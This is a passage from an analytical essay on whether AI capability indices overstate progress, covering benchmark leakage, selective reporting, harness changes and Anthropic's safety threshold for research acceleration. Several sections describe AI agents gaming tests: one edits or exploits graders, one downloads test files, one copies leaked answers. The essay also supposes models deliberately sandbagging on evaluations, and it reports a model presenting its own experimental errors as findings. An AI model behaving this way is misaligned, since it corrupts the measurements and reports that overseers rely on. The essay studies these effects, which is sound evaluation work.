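Reinforcement learning on coding and math tasks could have the same effect on a larger scale, since these tasks resemble many current benchmarks. In Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that held for ordinary scores can fail once optimization pushes the scores far outside their old range. Older models' coding scores may have tracked their general ability well because nobody had trained them hard on similar tasks.

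### Leaked questions

A model may also see the test questions during training. If a leak helps every model equally, the fit lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaves the models' capability estimates unchanged. A leak distorts the index when it helps some models more than others, and it distorts the slope when it helps newer models more than older ones.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models for leaked benchmark questions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although none of these questions had been in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with their reference solutions, and copied the misspelling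 "examble" from one of them.

To estimate what the leaks were worth, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong and recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. Assuming the usual steepness, its drop equals about 5.7 index points, but the real inflation is probably smaller, because the model could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The adjustment puts ERNIE at 17% on GSM8K, where GPT-4o mini scored 91% in 2024. However, the method misses paraphrased questions and any question that a model memorized but didn't write out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research in which paraphrased test questions got past the text-matching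 filters that developers use to keep tests out of training data.

One badly affected model can matter more than many slightly affected ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes an equation of the same form as the one above, with a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, models with higher scores are still usually better. If huge errors are common enough, higher scores can mean worse models among the top scorers, because the highest scores mostly belong to the models with the largest errors. The four base models look a little like this second case, and a series that keeps only record-setters would have kept ERNIE.

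Most of the 20 benchmarks are old and nearly saturated for frontier models, so leaks in them would hardly affect the latest part of a lab's trend. Leaks in the newest, hardest tests would affect it much more. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, so no solutions existed online at the time, according to Epoch AI. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recently replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its own capability index.

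MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are worth about 3.7 and 5.2 index points on this one benchmark. The changed tasks may simply be harder, but the replication can't show how much harder because it included no model known to be free of tuning.

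Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to have information about some hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, asks for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks, the model wrote out hidden requirements on 9, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Choral ranges are fairly standard, so some of these requirements may have been good guesses. But Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model still followed the rule, which guessing doesn't explain well.

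The difference in how much of the test Kimi K3 and K3.1 recall matters more for a slope than how much either model recalls. If the newer model recalls more, the gap between their scores overstates the improvement in capability. This evidence covers one pair of models and one benchmark. Recall would have to increase on many benchmarks at once to move an index much, which the ERNIE results suggest is possible when a developer is careless about its pretraining data.

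### The same ranking with a different trend

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that if the ranking of models stays the same after doubtful benchmarks are removed, this is only weak evidence that an index's trend is reliable. People often cite such stable rankings to defend an index.

Zhu fitted a capability scale much like the ECI to 4,605 scores for 782 models, and used it to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. Ten benchmarks connected older models to newer ones, and Zhu could check nine of them for signs that models from different years scored higher or lower than their overall capability predicted. Six showed such signs, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Leaked test questions could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

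Zhu then refitted the scale without the six. The new ranking of 496 models matched the old one almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price trend changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |
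| Correct each estimate toward its group's average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Draw many plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |

The figures are falls in the natural logarithm of the price, with the equivalent percentages in brackets. Removing the six benchmarks slowed the decline by 0.51 in the first row and 0.40 in the second. The third row uses the method that Zhu committed to before seeing the results, and there the change was only 0.17 and could have been zero.

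The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six suspect ones. Removing those six changed the spacing between models, which roughly halved the estimated price of an extra unit of capability and so slowed the price trend. Zhu's result is good evidence that suspect benchmarks can distort a trend without noticeably changing the ranking, but it doesn't show that they distort a capability trend by a similar amount. A single lab's slope depends on the gaps between a few models, so it is probably more exposed to this distortion than Zhu's average over hundreds of models.

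### Choosing which results count

A lab can raise its scores without changing its models by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4.

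Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The error bars were around 20 points or more, so the 17-point difference between identical copies can be explained by chance. A company that publishes only the higher rating therefore reports a score inflated by chance. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

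Chatbot Arena's ratings aren't part of the ECI, but the same selection can happen when a lab chooses among candidate models using its own benchmarks. This is regressional Goodhart, in which choosing the highest score also selects for favorable errors. Suppose luck moves a candidate's index score by about 2 points in either direction. The best of ten equally good candidates will then score about 3.1 points too high on average, and the best of twenty about 3.7. A lab that starts testing many candidates gets a small jump, and then almost nothing from testing more. Adding benchmarks reduces the luck in each score, and therefore this bias.

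A lab can inflate the index more by choosing which benchmarks to include. Say a new model leads its predecessor by 8 points on average across 40 benchmarks, but the lead on any one benchmark typically differs from this average by 6 points. If the lab keeps only the 20 benchmarks with the largest leads, the average lead rises to about 12.8 points. A long list of benchmarks doesn't prevent this, because the selection biases the whole list.

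Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards limit this kind of selection in the ECI, but developers supply many of the scores in public data. In Zhu's table, developers supplied 26% of all scores and 40% of those on the ten connecting benchmarks, where errors spread furthest.

Anthropic bases the AECI on benchmarks that its staff already tracked, which gives some protection against gaming. There are innocent reasons why one system card used 11 evaluations and another used 67, but because the number changes, Anthropic could choose evaluations selectively without outsiders being able to detect it. Publishing the list of evaluations before testing a model would prevent most of this, even if Anthropic kept the questions secret.

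Reusing the same benchmarks is harder to avoid. *BAITBENCH* lists it as a way for test information to reach a model even when no test question enters the training data. Each time researchers keep a training change because it scored better on a benchmark, they fit the model a little more closely to that benchmark. A lab that tracks hundreds of internal benchmarks during development could unintentionally fit its models to all of them.

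### Changing the setup

Changing the testing software alone can raise a score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. The higher-scoring run also cost less, \$19,000 instead of \$26,000, so extra spending can't explain the improvement.

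OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as having saturated the test at 99.9%. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. The new version scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the older one on the standard setup, while changing the setup had raised the older version's score by 37 points. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, cite a similar 2024 finding by METR that, on some agentic tasks, changing how it ran a model made much more difference than changing the model version.

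I wouldn't call the 99.9% result gaming, because customers may well use the model with similar software and ARC Prize published both results. But if an index compares a new model's score on the adapted setup with an old model's score on the standard one, part of the gap comes from the software. Combining benchmarks gives little protection against this, because better software or more computing power per question can raise scores on most agentic benchmarks at once.

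The remedy is to rerun the older models with the new setup. A change that helps every model by 4 points would add a false jump of 4 points if only new models received it, and no jump if all of them did. But an older model may be unable to use the new software well, and people then have to decide whether the ability to use it counts as capability. An index that keeps each model's best configuration, as the AECI does, in effect treats that ability as part of capability.

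### Choosing release dates

A lab can also flatten its public slope by letting its release delays grow. If the delays grow by 4 months each year, a year of progress spreads over 16 months of releases, so a true doubling from 15 to 30 points a year looks like only a 1.5-fold increase.

A lab can't hide acceleration for long by lengthening its release delays without losing customers to competitors, since after three years its releases would be a further year behind. A lab that has been holding models back can also appear to accelerate by releasing them in quick succession. Dating models by when staff first had them, as METR did at Anthropic, helps with both problems, though this requires access to the lab's records. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help. Safety testing and chip shortages can also delay a release, so a long delay isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

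### Models that exploit the test

Models can inflate their own scores through reward hacking, which *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, defines as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work. For example, an agent might edit the program that grades it or look up stored answers.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the broader term "unearned passes" for cases where an agent gets credit without meeting the intended requirements. One agent that had to write tests for a program downloaded the original test file from the internet. Another adjusted its output to match part of an answer that the task had leaked. The term also covers agents that passed despite putting their tests in the wrong file or stating facts missing from the documents they had retrieved. These last two cases show that the grader was weak,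 but there isn't enough evidence that the agents exploited it on purpose.

An unearned pass raises a model's score whether or not it was intentional, although intent matters for judging whether the model is trustworthy. If newer models get more unearned passes, score inflation would grow with capability and steepen the trend. This is plausible, since a more capable agent can find more weaknesses in a grader. The inflation would affect many agentic benchmarks at once but not multiple-choice tests, so it could distort an index made up largely of agentic coding tests more than a broad one.

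Careful auditing can remove much of this. In the *OWE-Bench* audit, AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each finding against the commands the agent had used. An exploit counted only if the commands showed its purpose, because models differ in how much of their reasoning is visible. If an index used corrected scores for new models but uncorrected scores for old ones, the correction would make progress look slower.

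A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. The index would then be too low, and the error could affect many benchmarks at once if the model can recognize tests in general. None of the cases described here shows this happening to a capability index.

### Looking slow on purpose

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant of Goodhart's law covers cases where someone with different goals reacts to the measure. They link it to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a figure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. If a regulator slows any lab whose slope ratio passes 2, labs close to that threshold have a reason to keep their measured ratio below it.

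Looking slow is technically easier than looking fast, because a lab has to find something that works to inflate a score but can lower one by testing the model with less computing power, using old software, or leaving out the configuration that does best. It can also stop adding hard benchmarks and let saturation flatten the slope, which from outside looks the same as ordinary neglect. An accidental shortage of hard benchmarks has the same effect as a deliberate one, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's shortage for Claude Mythos Preview was deliberate.

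Two things make it harder for a lab to keep its index score artificially low. Anyone who can use a released model can retest it and publish a higher score. A lab that sells its models also wants to advertise good results, and a low index score would conflict with the high benchmark scores in its own announcements. Neither protection works for models that only the lab's staff can use, which matter most for catching an acceleration early.

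### How much of Anthropic's acceleration could be inflation

METR's fitted slope for Anthropic rose from about 15 points a year to 29. Score inflation would have to have grown by 14 points in the year after October 2025 to explain the whole increase. That much inflation would raise a model's score on a typical unsaturated benchmark from 50% to about 92%. The documented cases are much smaller. Kimi's drop on changed DeepSWE tasks was worth about 5 points on one benchmark, and the ERNIE leaks were worth at most about 6 on average, counting only the questions that the researchers detected.

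A partial effect is more plausible. If the scores of Anthropic's newest models were inflated by 5 points more than those of its October 2025 models, the true slope would be 24 and the ratio would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. If the newest scores were 5 points too low, the ratio would be nearly 2.3. Both ratios lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. None of the evidence above measures inflation in the AECI, so we don't yet know which ratio is closer to the truth.

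Anthropic could test this without much work. It could write changed versions of a sample of its benchmark tasks and run both its best model from October 2025 and its newest one on the original and changed tasks. If the older model drops by 3 index points and the newer one by 8, inflation has grown by about 5 points. Comparing the drops works even if the changed tasks are harder, since both models face the same added difficulty. In the same kind of comparison on changed DeepSWE tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only about 1.5 points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks.

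## Whether index gains carry over to real work

Even a capability index free of score inflation could mislead, because benchmark tasks usually have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. Real work often starts from a vague request, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, most benchmarks so far have used fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving math problems, and people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

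The best evidence on whether index gains carry over comes from work that nobody designed as a test, judged by the standards of the people who need it. If the index tracks capability outside tests, models with higher scores should do this work better. Measuring acceleration from the slope also requires that a point gained in 2026 improve the work as much as a point gained in 2024.

### Epoch AI's own work

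Epoch AI has tried models on tasks that its staff do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but when people graded their work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

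*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, that tested six models on five categories of work, including graphic design and research planning. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it met, using the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

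The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models. An automatic test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

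The 17-point gap in November is large for two models with nearly the same index score. If grades rose with capability as steeply as we assumed in the earlier worked example, the gap would equal about 5 index points, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. But the sample has only five categories of work. If the gap between two models typically varies by 15 percentage points from one category to another, the 95% margin on the average gap would be about 19 points, which is larger than the gap.

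The two models may also be good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. An employer who needs more programming than math could see a gap between models that are close overall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two models tied on Epoch's work in October.

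Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Hong's result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's index score is inflated, and better evidence that the index can't predict which of two closely matched models will do a particular organization's work better.

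The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also less negative than it sounds, partly because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered and keeps those they still fail. For example, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A perfect score is hard to achieve, too. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Work that needs no correction can therefore stay rare for a long time while average quality improves, and then become common quickly.

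Hong also found that two Claude models could analyze a data center as well as a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any benchmark that uses an AI to judge quality.

The two rounds can't yet provide a slope. Anthropic's leading model went from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Those figures would show a large gain for Anthropic only if the tasks and grading strictness had stayed the same, and removing mastered tasks lowers later averages. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that using ever more complex benchmarks to predict job automation is fundamentally flawed. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

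### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index has a larger sample of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers on Upwork to do, such as animating a product or drawing up interior designs. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

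On the AECI, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, scored 5.8 points higher than Opus 4.8. If score inflation had produced that whole lead, Fable 5 should have automated about as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, which automated roughly 20 of the 240. Fable 5 automated about 38. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so at least part of Anthropic's 2026 jump carried over to the freelance projects, which probably did not resemble the company's benchmarks much.

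The rise from 2.5% is harder to interpret because the testing setup also improved. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first evaluations gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the freelancers had spent an average of 29 hours. The Center for AI Safety and its partner Scale AI then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The center also used stronger scaffolds for its newest results, which may explain some of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

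Human judgment alone doesn't make a test realistic. OpenAI's GDPval also has experts compare AI output with a professional's, on tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied on 74% of the tasks, while the best result on the freelance projects was 4%. Both benchmarks provide all the necessary information at the start and allow no questions or feedback. However, the freelance projects take people about four times as long and mostly require visual or audio work, at which models are weaker. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects to imitate a messy workplace. Its tasks take people about two hours, and the best score was 30%.

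Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with how useful AI is at work. They think high scores would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI could take over whole jobs. Similarly, an AI lab could delegate most of its well-defined tasks to models and still depend on people to choose the experiments and notice when a result makes no sense.

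### How well the AECI predicted time horizons

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR published its measurement, which allows a direct test of the AECI against METR's time horizons.

METR then measured a horizon of more than 16 hours for an early version of the model. Few of METR's tasks are longer than that, so it could not measure more precisely. The result is consistent with 40 hours, but also with 17 or 100.

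The 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete four times out of five, gave a sharper test because it lay within METR's range. The forecast was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same forecaster, who now works on the ECI, later recalculated the relationship in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, using the scores in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card. This lowered the prediction to 4.6 hours, but the original forecast is the fairer test because it came before the measurement.

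The recalculated forecasts imply that the 80% horizon doubles about every four AECI points, so METR's measurement was about 3 points below the original forecast and about 2 points below the revised one. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend. If the AECI overstated the model's capability by 2 or 3 points, a third to a half of that lead would disappear.

The forecaster suggests that the shortfall may instead arise because METR tested a version from February or March, while the AECI score was for the version Anthropic launched on April 7. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial difference between the early and launch versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. A similar difference in software engineering could explain the shortfall, but checking this would require testing the launch version.

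### Why agreement between tests is weak evidence

Even a perfect match between the index and time horizons would not show that index gains carry over to real work, partly because both measures rise over time. Suppose a series of models gains 20 index points at a steady rate, and two tests each score the models about 1.4 points too high or too low, with unrelated errors. A line fitted to the two sets of scores would still explain about 89% of the variation, even though being ahead of the trend on one test would not predict being ahead on the other. The line behind the Mythos Preview forecast explained more than 99%, but it covered few models.

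The tests also share a format. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's tasks as written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, with a program that scores the result. Most benchmarks in a capability index have a similar design. Training that makes models better at clearly specified, automatically graded tasks will raise all of these scores, so the tests would agree closely even if the models had not improved at work without clear instructions.

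For example, suppose a lab's models used to gain 15 points a year on well-specified tasks and now gain 29, while their judgment on open-ended problems has kept improving by 10 points a year. Ordinary benchmarks, which test well-specified tasks, would all show the pace nearly doubling, a slope ratio of 1.9. If real work depended equally on both abilities, progress on it would have risen from 12.5 to 19.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.6. The benchmark scores would not be inflated in the usual sense, because the models would have improved that much at what the benchmarks test.

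METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, so slower progress on open-ended work wouldn't contradict it. But readers who treat METR's estimate of an about twofold speedup as the speedup in AI's usefulness are assuming that open-ended abilities improved at the same rate. The results on Epoch's tasks give some reason to doubt that, although they show only that models are worse at open-ended work, not that models are improving at it more slowly.

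Agreement between measures is more convincing when their errors are likely to differ. The freelance results are more informative than another coding benchmark would be, because people judged the work and it required different skills.

### Market demand and user votes

Sales provide another check, since customers pay for models to do work. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. It estimated the models' capability from benchmark scores using a method similar to the ECI's but a different set of benchmarks.

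Zhang and colleagues found that a top model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks, mostly because customers move to newer models from rival companies. In their model of demand, the rate at which a version loses share equals buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in its rivals' capability. This prediction matched the actual rates on average across twelve kinds of use, including in data they had not used to fit the model. Benchmarks therefore seem to measure something buyers care about.

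How much users care about better models depends on the work. In programming, a top model's share of usage halves in about nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share does not decline at all. Perhaps older models already translate well enough, or perhaps the benchmarks don't measure what makes a good translation. Either way, a rise in the index predicts more about demand for programming than about demand in general. Programming makes up half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies.

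Buyers also read benchmark results, so their choices are not independent of the index. A company might switch to a new model because of its scores and find out only later whether it works better. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and the marketplace doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use the labs' own apps.

Sales data might still help detect growing score inflation. If scores increasingly overstate the usefulness of newer models, a one-point lead on the index should bring in less extra revenue in 2026 than it did in 2024. That extra revenue could also shrink because buyers care less about capability once models are good enough for their purposes. If it did not shrink, growing inflation would be less likely.

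User votes are a weaker check. In their audit of published AI research, Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI as their main scale and Chatbot Arena ratings as an alternative. This helps show whether their conclusions depend on the choice of scale, but it doesn't measure how closely votes follow the index. Also, once two models both give answers that look good to an ordinary user, voters may be unable to tell which one is right about a difficult problem. Ratings could then saturate while capability kept rising, so a growing gap between ratings and index scores wouldn't necessarily mean the index was inflated.

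### A steady gap and a widening one

Like score inflation, a gap between performance on tests and performance at real work doesn't change the slope if it stays constant. If the gap widens, progress at real work looks faster than it is.

Percentages are a poor way to tell these cases apart. The table below compares a benchmark of difficulty 140 with a kind of real work of difficulty 160, using the same steepness as earlier for both.

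| Model's capability | Benchmark score | Success at real work | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 15% | 1% | 15 |
| 140 | 50% | 3% | 47 |
| 150 | 85% | 15% | 69 |
| 160 | 97% | 50% | 47 |
| 170 | 99% | 85% | 15 |

The gap is 20 index points in every row, but the difference in percentage points grows and then shrinks. People who see AI approach the maximum score on a benchmark while it still fails at most real work could easily conclude that it is improving more slowly at real work, even if the pace is the same. Converting success rates to log-odds and measuring how much they rise per index point would show whether the pace differs.

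The freelance projects allow a rough version of this check. The table below uses Mythos 5's AECI score for Fable 5 and estimates the score for Opus 4.6 by assuming that the model lay on Anthropic's old trend.

| Model | AECI | Projects automated | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 150 | 4.2% | −3.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.3% | −2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.3 | 15.8% | −1.67 |

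The log-odds rose by about 0.14 per index point between the first two models and by about 0.13 between the last two, so an index point brought nearly as much improvement in freelance work in the second step as in the first. A steady gap would produce this result.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each rate is uncertain by at least 0.1 in either direction because so few projects succeeded, and the better scaffold may have helped in the first step. The three models also all came out between February and June 2026, so you would need comparable results for models from before October 2025 to show that the gap stayed steady across Anthropic's acceleration.

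A better study would give the same real tasks to Claude models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, using the same scaffold. Experts would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The study would have to keep tasks that models have already mastered and include enough easy tasks for the oldest models to succeed sometimes. Otherwise, the scores would start near zero and researchers couldn't measure the earlier slope.

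Experts could also review work that has already passed automatic tests. Suppose they would accept 60% of an older model's passing solutions but only 40% of a newer model's. Passing the tests would then be a less reliable sign of usable work for the newer model. The comparison should use only tasks that both models passed, because the newer model also passes harder tasks, on which good work is more difficult to produce. With 100 passing solutions from each model, a drop from 60% to 40% would be clearly larger than expected from chance.

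## Safety thresholds tied to the slope, and other measures to set beside it

Anthropic has already written a doubling of progress into its safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. Under the version that took effect on July 8, the company can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a comparable cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

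- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations.
- Automated research or engineering is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

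Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which a lab at double the rate would make in one year. Each ninefold gain adds roughly the same number of index points, so on an index the rule amounts to a slope ratio of 2.

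METR's fitted slope for Anthropic in October 2026 was 29 points a year. If the fastest earlier pace was 15, Anthropic has to reach 30 to double it. The threshold is higher if the comparison is with Anthropic's pace without AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, that pace would be about 18 points a year, and Anthropic would have to reach 36. The policy doesn't name an index or specify how sure Anthropic must be that progress has doubled. METR's interval for the ratio of the current pace to the earlier one is 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that as the range of plausible values gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, before allowing for the choice of scale.

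### What happens when Anthropic crosses it

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and have AI analyze the logs, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had already launched the security projects.

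Stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model, appear only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to them on its own. It does promise to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

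Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it decides that it has, it must submit a heavily redacted risk report to a full outside review, so the company could avoid a mandatory review by concluding that progress has not quite doubled. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can demand a review anyway.

### How Anthropic has applied the threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how little the survey could show. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to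 the surrounding software. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

Five of the 16 employees did not give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the employees who had given it. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries of these conversations, but thought that following up with only one group could bias the result.

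Of METR's criticisms, the most relevant to the slope was that Anthropic had addressed only the full automation of research. Progress could become far faster even if people still chose the direction, provided AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. METR recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, including algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

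In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which had a private version of the report, derived a figure of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell that Anthropic was so close to the limit. On a baseline of 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, far too small to measure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

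The August report also described an internal model, Model 2, that shows why a threshold for automated research shouldn't rely on the index alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects the company built it for internal research and didn't give it a broad set of skills. If so, a lab could speed up its research considerably with a model that barely moves the index. The speedup would show up in the index only when the research produced better general models.

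In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra argued the same week that the company had already met it, based on METR's finding that progress was about twice as fast. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice" is enough, but harder to defend if the 36-point bar is the right one, though that bar depends on METR's guess about AI's share.

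Anthropic also changed its threshold as it got closer to it. The April version required only that progress be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose new ideas had become so scarce that Anthropic would gain only 10 points a year without AI, but it gains 22 with AI. The ratio would be 2.2, which meets the April condition. The July version also compares the 22 points with the fastest earlier pace, 15. That ratio is about 1.5, so Anthropic would not meet the new condition. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that a constant overall pace would not be a sign of this. The reason is fair, but changing the threshold five weeks before reporting that it hasn't been crossed invites suspicion. Someone outside the company should approve such changes.

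### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

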